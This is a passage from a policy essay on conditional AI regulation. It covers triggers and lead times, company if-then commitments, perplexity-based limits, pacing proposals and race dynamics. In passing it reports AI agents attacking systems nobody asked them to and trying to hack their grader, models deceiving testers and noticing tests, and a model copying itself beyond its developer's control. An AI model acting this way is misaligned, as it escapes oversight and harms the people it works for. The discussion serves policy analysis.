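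A power to halt deployment would also narrow the disagreement, because an agency could hold it without ever using it. It would fill the largest gap in Winter and Bullock's programme while leaving most developers alone. But Winter and Bullock fear that a president might abuse this kind of power, and since *Slaughter* a president could probably fire any federal commissioner who refused to use it against a disfavoured company. Congress could require a supermajority of commissioners to approve each halt, but the Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements can prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

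## Rules that take effect only when a trigger is met

Winter and Bullock leave open when a government should stop preparing and start restricting. With a conditional rule, a government decides this in advance by choosing a *trigger*, an observable condition that brings a rule or response into force. People who disagree about whether dangerous AI will come in 2028 or 2050 can still agree on what to do if it comes.

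A complete conditional rule has five parts. Suppose a legislature fears that AI models will help novices make nerve agents.

- The indicator is what officials measure, such as how often novices complete the hard steps of the process in supervised trials with a model's help.
- The threshold is the result that counts, perhaps success in one trial out of ten.
- The response is what happens next, such as a ban on publishing the weights of any model that reaches the threshold.
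- The judge is whoever decides that a model has reached the threshold.
- The ending is the condition that lifts the response, for instance that all suppliers of the key ingredients screen their customers.

A triggered rule needs to specify who decides whether its trigger has been met, or developers will decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them. It also needs an end condition, because without one it is an ordinary ban with a delayed start.

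### A flood plan whose dates can move

Water engineers have used conditional plans for longer than AI policymakers have. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues described a method they called *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners list possible measures and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. They map which measures could follow which, choose what to do first, and decide what to monitor so that they can switch measures in time.

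The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London from tidal floods. The Thames Barrier has held back storm surges since 1982, but it will eventually be too small if the sea keeps rising. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the plan in 2012. It expected the sea to rise about 90 centimetres by 2100 but had also tested its options against a rise of 2.7 metres. The agency risked wasting billions of pounds if it built for 2.7 metres at once, and leaving London exposed if it built only for 90 centimetres.

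The agency chose to maintain and raise the existing defences first, and to decide later whether to improve the barrier or build a new one. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. In its 2023 update, the agency moved the deadline for the barrier decision from 2050 to 2040, which leaves 30 years to design and build what London needs by about 2070. It also moved the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

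People still need to interpret the indicators. In the winter of 2013–14 the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, which is about the most that engineers think is safe in a year. Most of those closures were due to rivers swollen by exceptional rain, and the number fell again afterwards. A rule that responded automatically to one year's closures would have been triggered by a wet winter rather than a lasting trend.

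The Thames is an easy case because the sea rises by millimetres a year, tide gauges measure it well, and nobody gains by hiding the result. The planners' choice of threshold also has no effect on the sea, whereas AI companies might change their behaviour in response to one.

### How early the trigger must come

Let D be the level of an indicator at which the danger begins, r its yearly rate of progress, and L the lead time of the response in years. While officials prepare the response, the indicator rises by r × L. The response will be ready in time only if the trigger T is no higher than

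T = D − r × L.

If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year and a new barrier takes 30 years to complete, planners must commit to building it when the water is still 24 centimetres below the old barrier's limit.

One possible indicator for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a response that takes 18 months needs a trigger at least 21 points below the danger level. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The table shows how far below the danger level the trigger must be under other assumptions.

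| Lead time | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 18 months | 9 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 years | 24 | 56 | 112 |

Officials have to forecast the rate of progress, which has changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time developers began to rely more on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Models without reasoning skills from this training have improved by only 6 points a year. A government that expected that rate and needed 18 months to respond would have set its trigger 9 points below the level at which its response had to be in place. At 14 points a year, models gain 9 points in less than eight months, so the response would have arrived ten months late.

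The rate may be changing again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief*, nearly 12 points above the June record. That is a pace of about 28 points a year, though five months are too few to establish a trend. If progress sped up steadily from 14 to 28 points a year during the 18 months, the trigger would have to be set 31.5 points early.

Officials also need a margin for late and imprecise measurements. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, so outsiders relying on public scores would have learned of its abilities about four months late. At 14 points a year, scores rise almost 5 points in that time. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so its true score could plausibly be 3 points above the estimate of 162.5. With both corrections, the trigger must be set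 about 29 points below the level where the danger begins. If the danger began at 200, the trigger would be 171, which Claude Fable 5.2 has already passed.

Nobody knows whether the danger begins at 200 or corresponds to any particular score. The index averages many abilities, while a catastrophe might depend on one. A government that can only estimate a range for D could use the low end to trigger light requirements, such as extra testing, and a higher level to trigger stricter ones. It could also shorten the lead time. Cutting it from 18 months to six would move the trigger 14 points closer to the danger and spare developers a year of restrictions that might prove unnecessary.

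### Promises made by companies

Conditional rules for AI usually take the form of *if-then commitments*. As Karnofsky (2024) describes them, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that companies can make such a promise without agreeing on whether the major risks are imminent.

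Anthropic published the first detailed framework of this kind in September 2023. The original version committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks by May 2024, and by September 2024 sixteen companies had said they would establish similar ones.

One of these triggers worked in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The company acted as a precaution, since it had not shown that the model had reached the threshold. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against theft by some insiders.

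In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests often gave ambiguous results, and that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. In the new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

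Critics replied that a promise is worth little if a company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive. Chris Painter of METR also worried that, without sharp thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's reasons are serious, since a pause by one company may not reduce the danger from others. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition and ambiguous tests in 2023, and if its commitment held only while rivals behaved well, it should have said so from the start.

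The two episodes suggest that voluntary triggers can bring in safeguards that a company can adopt on its own, but are much less effective at stopping it from competing. The law does not yet correct this weakness. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But developers may change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so they can still remove a trigger before reaching it.

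A trigger's effect also depends on who decides that it has been met. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' November report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Under a voluntary policy, her conclusion has no formal effect. Anthropic later decided to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, and Tech Trenches similarly objects that outsiders never saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work it is waiting for is good enough.

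### Indicators that lose touch with the danger

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have protected small companies, and it was a plausible proxy for capability when the best models cost about that much. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have revised the computing threshold but not the $100 million figure, which was set in the bill itself.

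In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. The figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases, but even ten times that amount would be well below the threshold. V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive said had cost more than $100 million. As training gets cheaper, increasingly capable models will therefore fall below a threshold fixed in dollars.

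Computing power has a similar weakness as a trigger. The California and New York laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A company that has trained even one model above the threshold still has to publish a safety framework, but duties that apply to each frontier model separately could miss some of the most capable ones.

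Measuring capability directly avoids this problem, but the tests soon become too easy. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a case from METR's test of how long a task AI can complete. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. If a law had set a trigger at 24 hours, nobody could have told from this estimate whether the model had reached it.

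An index built from many benchmarks lasts longer, because new tests can replace old ones, but developers can still influence it. Epoch AI warns that developers may optimize for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look better than they are. A legal trigger would create the opposite incentive, since a developer just below the threshold would want its model to score badly. Officials would need testers who try to bring out a model's full ability, instead of relying on scores that companies submit.

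### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different indicator, *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests common limits based on it. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

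Pachocki argues that this one number has tracked general capability through several generations of models. OpenAI measures it on a private collection of its own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a common limit until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

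OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published eight days later, proposes that each successive limit require proof of adequate safeguards. The plan is incomplete as a conditional rule because it has an indicator and a response but no exact threshold. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

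There may be little time to fill these gaps. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Loss falls as models improve, so the trigger must be set above the danger level to leave time to respond. If the danger began at 0.70, a response that needs 18 months would have needed a trigger at about 0.73 at the old rate and 0.93 at the new one. OpenAI's loss fell below 0.93 before the release of GPT-4.

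Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measurements but objects that loss describes a model only as it is at the end of *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes next. The table gives four OpenAI models' losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as Faisal reports them.

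| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. This mismatch between loss and capability can last for years. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Their scores on Epoch AI's index differ by 27 points.

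Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by manipulating the measure, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what its developers want. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives supporting figures from Anthropic. In its automated tests, models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because stronger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a further point from Kaplan's reply, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

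Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept most of these criticisms but still support the limit. They show that cheating could be easy, since a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. Independent auditors would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one. Unused training methods would also build up into an *overhang*, so a thief or a company that broke the agreement could advance very quickly. But they think the time gained would probably be worth these risks, and that companies could later extend a working agreement to reinforcement learning.

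Their defence works only if companies treat the perplexity limit as a first step, not a replacement for stronger measures. Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements" and conceded that loss misses advances outside pretraining, so the two companies' positions are closer than their headlines suggest. Kaplan would combine a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and would have outside auditors work inside the companies. Several indicators are harder to cheat than one, but they give companies more to argue about unless the agreement specifies what happens when the indicators conflict.

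### Whether anyone acts on the trigger

An accurate indicator is useless if nobody responds to it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that past AI milestones have changed little policy. They still recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests signs of deception or misalignment as triggers that a cautious person might have written in 2020. It notes that models have since shown these signs or nearly done so, and concludes that companies should pause now as if they had made the commitment then.

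That argument is partly convincing, because people in 2020 might have chosen poor triggers, and researchers have since learned that a model can deceive its testers without being able to cause a catastrophe. But people could use the same argument to explain away any threshold once they reach it. Officials can more easily tell learning from rationalization if they write down in advance which new evidence would justify ignoring a trigger.

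Most past milestones also had no response attached to them, so their poor record is weaker evidence against precommitment than it seems. When AI passed a difficult exam, no agency had to act. An early commitment at least specifies who must act, and lets them prepare before money and reputations depend on whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic's experience shows that such a commitment is not enough when acting is expensive and the organisation that made it can rewrite it.

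Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) proposes that a public authority keep a register of such plans. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what they would do in a given scenario, the threshold for acting, and the resources they would commit. One scenario might be a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, which existing company frameworks do not clearly cover. Participants could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The bonds would have to be large, because a company that stood to lose $5 billion by pausing would lose less by forfeiting a $100 million bond.

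Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was, even if they understood the stakes. This is a reason for any agreement between rivals to set an exact threshold, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. False alarms would still damage the agreement, because each would increase pressure to relax the standard.

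*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the idea to countries, which would agree to act when AI reached specified red lines. It considers the objection that countries would race to the brink and hope to stop there, and answers that once the most powerful countries had signed, each would want to verify that the others complied. That could help with enforcement, but the treaty would also have to set its red lines early enough for countries to respond before the brink, and an international response may take a long time.

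### Rules that end unless someone renews them

A *sunset clause* acts as a trigger for repeal by making a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This partly addresses the fear that early AI rules will stay in force after the reasons for them are gone.

Expiry dates often have less effect than intended. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the others until they lapsed in 2020. But renewal can be the right decision. In 1977 Congress suspended a planned ban on saccharin for 18 months to allow more research, then repeatedly extended the suspension as the case for a ban weakened.

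Accidental expiry may be the greater danger for a rule against extreme harm. The earlier $10 billion rule halves the chance of a $10 trillion loss. If that chance is 1% a year without the rule, letting it lapse for a year would save $10 billion but give up $50 billion of expected protection. The net loss of $40 billion equals the cost of keeping the rule for four years when it isn't needed. A short automatic extension while legislators debate would reduce this danger, provided they could not use it indefinitely.

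Evidence is also a better basis for repeal than a calendar date. Legislators could, for example, tie repeal to a finding by independent testers that several generations of models gave novices no meaningful help with weapons, even with safeguards removed. The adaptive speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is similar, since the cap rises only when the regulator's evidence improves.

Companies may still prefer a fixed date, because it is easier to plan around than a condition. The EU chose fixed dates when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A rule for frontier AI could use both a date and a condition, with a deadline for legislators to vote and a published list of the evidence they should consider beforehand.

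## Slowing a technology when safety progress and rivals are uncertain

When AI reaches a trigger, a government might slow its development. Slowing down can reduce or increase the danger, depending on where the danger comes from and how people use the extra time.

### Danger per month and danger per step

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe during that period is

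P = 1 − e^(−H).

At a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, a year has a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

Some of the danger of AI comes from using it and some from improving it. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use. It grows every month because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far developers advance, regardless of how long they take.

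Suppose models in use carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the whole advance to the next generation carries a step hazard of 0.12.

| Time taken | Effect of added safety research | Hazard from use | Hazard from progress | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 24 months | None | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 30% |
| 24 months | Halves both hazards | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 16% |

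The extra year makes this technology safer only if research cuts both hazards by more than a third. A complete pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but people keep using the existing models.

### The pacing proposals

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for *pacing* AI, which means controlling when AI above a given level of ability appears. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted to be able to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

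A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* listed four options for the United States.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies might stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the added time comes while models are still relatively weak |
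| Older models for research | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Auditors must recognise what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | No company may cause more than a 1% existential risk per month | Everything depends on the assessors' judgment |

The project recommends starting with a pause and working towards a risk limit, with either a minimum share for safety research or older research models in between. Regulators would struggle to enforce a minimum share, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The project would therefore make companies publish this work, so that a company using its safety share to build stronger models would pay the whole cost of research that benefits its rivals.

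The project thinks a risk limit would be best if assessors could apply it well. A company with good evidence of safety could move quickly, and every company would have a reason to choose a safer design even if it was less efficient. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked.

A limit of 1% a month is also very loose. American aviation rules allow a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies stayed at the 1% limit for 18 months, the cumulative hazard would be 0.54 and the chance of catastrophe about 42%. If they took 30 months, the chance would be 59%. Policy therefore needs to limit total risk as well as monthly risk, or a company could obey the monthly limit and still create more danger by going more slowly.

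In September, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

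Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. Models can now deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. Anthropic has committed to the evaluators. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but without them rivals would have little reason to believe a promise to slow down.

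The think tank IFP is more hesitant. It thinks some preparation is justified, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centres. But it says "pacing" could mean many different policies. It also says people understand the trend towards automating AI research much better than they understand the acceleration likely to follow, or the risks of that acceleration.

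### How productive safety research has to be

All these proposals assume that extra time will produce protection, and Gan calculates how much it would have to produce. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit deals with uncertainty about the technology's danger, but here the government is uncertain about safety research. The government promises that the hazard rate will never exceed a ceiling and that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake.

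The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The ceiling is a hazard rate of about 0.049 a month for three companies together. The main calculation has five steps:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
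2. Research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months before rounding.
4. The government has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.
5. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

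Reaching 57% may still not be enough, because a company that spends everything on safety cannot improve its models. Gan therefore tests a policy that companies could follow, starting with a year of only safety research. Computing power quadruples during that year, so a company can then repeat the full-speed path a year late using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety.

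This policy fulfils both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. If research is fully as productive as assumed, another version of the policy reduces that loss to 4.1% and also leaves an 8% risk. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed level, nobody has shown whether any policy could fulfil both promises.

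The numbers come from the judgments of one group. The AI Futures Project gave the 75% figure "for the sake of example", along with a guess that good regulation could lower it to around 40%. Gan derived the assumed productivity of research from that guess by treating the regulation as a one-year pause. A tight ceiling requires a certain amount of safety knowledge by a certain date whatever the figures are, but whether companies could acquire it in time depends on them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10%, with the ceiling and everything else unchanged, the final model's hazard would be only about four times the ceiling. Research would have to halve the hazard about 2.1 times, which would take six months of work, and would suffice even if it were a fifth as productive as the scenario assumes.

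If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares that delay AI by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule about older research models would raise it by 16.8 points. A one-year pause at the very start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then spends less time at the stages where its models are most dangerous. This exception assumes that faster progress does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the computing power that built up during the pause could do more harm than the pause prevented.

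Companies can also do more safety research without slowing down. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines what happens if they take the computing power from customers instead of from the development of stronger models. If customers give up 11.5% of their services during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. The reduction is smaller than under the year-long delay, but a rival gains no time.

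### When a delay is worth most

Supporters of pacing disagree about when to use a limited amount of delay. The AI Futures Project wants most of it late, when models are more dangerous and can help with safety research. But in Gan's basic scenario, a one-year pause for safety research works best at the beginning, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, because early findings protect every later model and the models in use during the pause are still fairly safe. In the scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a government that waits for obvious danger may act too late to prevent most of it.

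If stronger models make research three times as productive and half of the early findings stop being useful along the way, the best time to start the pause moves to the tenth month. Waiting until then leaves a risk of 27%, only slightly below the 30% left by a pause that starts at once. On these assumptions, a government that cannot tell which case it is in loses little by starting early.

Slowing AI development before AI can automate software engineering is harder to justify. Some members of the AI Futures Project expect clear benefits from aggressive pacing now, while others expect little or none. Early pacing could use up America's lead over China before the most dangerous period, but it could also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which would preserve the lead. The whole team supports an immediate trial of moderate measures, such as a minimum share of 5% to 20% for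 safety research.

### People who die during the delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure ageing. The paper considers only the interests of people already alive.

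Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is what they would have if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it now rather than never raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. Jones's growth model is similarly sensitive to whether AI lengthens lives.

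People can also wait and launch a safer system later. When Bostrom includes this choice in his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and gains too little if it is very slow. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

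In these results, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5%, based on 40 years of remaining life. With a 50% chance of catastrophe, research would have to reduce that chance by more than 1.25 percentage points a year.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks that death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. His figure seems better for a delay of a few years because it reflects how many people would actually die in that time. Using it lowers the required progress to less than 0.4 points a year.

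Carlsmith objects more strongly to leaving out future generations. If they count, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys civilization first, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. Safety research could easily reduce a large AI risk by more than that, so he expects a delay of at least a few years to be worthwhile if governments could start and end it rationally. The same reasoning counts against some supporters of a pause, because waiting for a formal proof of safety could expose people to more danger than it prevents if the danger from AI is only 1% or research has stopped reducing it.

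The mathematician Olle Haggstrom is a harsher critic. He reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an introduction to the online version, the paper's author stresses that it omits other important factors. A reader in the online discussion complained that the paper's central assumption should have been more prominent. The reply was that the title includes it, and that voters and governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but many people care about grandchildren who have not been born yet, and the calculation leaves them out too.

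### Why a worse catastrophe may not stop a race

A government that wants to slow down may decide not to because it expects a rival to continue. Tan calls one version of this trap the *suicide region*, meaning conditions in which rational rivals deploy AI even though each expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose the winner of a race gains 100 and the loser nothing. Whoever deploys first, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and in which each rival loses D. Deploying first is worth 90 − 0.1D and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −0.1D, so going first is better by 90, whatever D is. If D is 2,000, going first is worth −110 and waiting is worth −200, so both rivals race, although both would be better off if neither deployed. The same is true for any D above 900, so rivals are more likely to be in this position when the potential catastrophe is worse.

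Tan predicts that smaller disasters would not stop the race either, because the prize would still be there. Sharing the prize equally would help, since neither rival would gain by going first. Holding the company that deploys the technology liable for harm might also help. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be that severe, so the prospect of paying for a lesser disaster could deter it from risking either. This works only if the developer expects a court to make it pay, which is doubtful when the developer is a government.

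The harm cancels out in this model because the rival will deploy anyway. Carlsmith gives an example in which the rival might hold back. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Let extinction be worth 0, a world led by your country 1, a world led by the rival v, and a shared outcome halfway between those two. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Restraint is then better whenever v is above about 0.11, so rushing makes sense only if your country considers the rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction.

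If its rival rushes, a country should probably rush too. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Each side does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A government that announces that its rival will never cooperate may make the rival less likely to do so.

Losing is worth almost nothing in Tan's model. If v is 0 in the other example, restraint is worth 0.45 and rushing is the better choice. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad losing would be. Timing also matters. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whom Tan cites, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first, but they studied rivals that had not yet started racing. Neither model helps with a government that doesn't believe AI is dangerous.

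### Experiments with an unknown threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have run experiments, designed with climate change in mind, to test whether people will pay to prevent a shared disaster. In their 2012 study, people played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Players could make non-binding proposals and pledges beforehand.

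Most groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold. They also cooperated well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips.

The payoffs explain why. A player whose group is one chip short of a known threshold can spend €1 to save €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. For €1, the player gets an expected €0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group is better off if someone buys it, but no player has a selfish reason to do so.

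In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. By the same arithmetic, another chip is worth buying only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Groups facing a narrow range often avoided the disaster, while groups facing a wider one almost always failed. Research that narrows the range may therefore do little for cooperation until the range is narrow enough to make another chip worth buying.

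A few governments with inspectors might cooperate better than the players, who risked small sums and could not enforce their pledges. But nobody knows how capable AI must become to be catastrophic, and the players failed to cooperate under similar uncertainty. Better evidence about how bad a catastrophe would be may not help much. An exact but arbitrary limit would help only if the agreement that set it also penalized governments for crossing it, because crossing it would not automatically cause a disaster.

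### Slowing alone and slowing together

A country that slows down alone can do so only until its rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models and methods. That year could be valuable if safety research is productive. A single company usually has a shorter lead. If it drops out, the remaining companies still create danger, but it can continue to publish safety research for them to use.

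An international agreement could delay development by years, and perhaps decades, but inspectors would have to verify compliance. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers and run in large, power-hungry data centres, which makes them relatively easy to find. Better algorithms are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a secret project kept up that rate, it could match a paused leader in a little over two years with a tenth of the leader's computing power, and in about four and a half years with a hundredth. However, a pause would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power could work for a few years, but doubts they would hold for decades.

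Restarting development is also difficult. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets and approve a safe model without telling competitors, but an international inspector might pass those secrets to a rival government. Countries could avoid this problem by banning all further development, but then they could not approve systems that proved safe. They could also share their methods, which the leading country would strongly resist.

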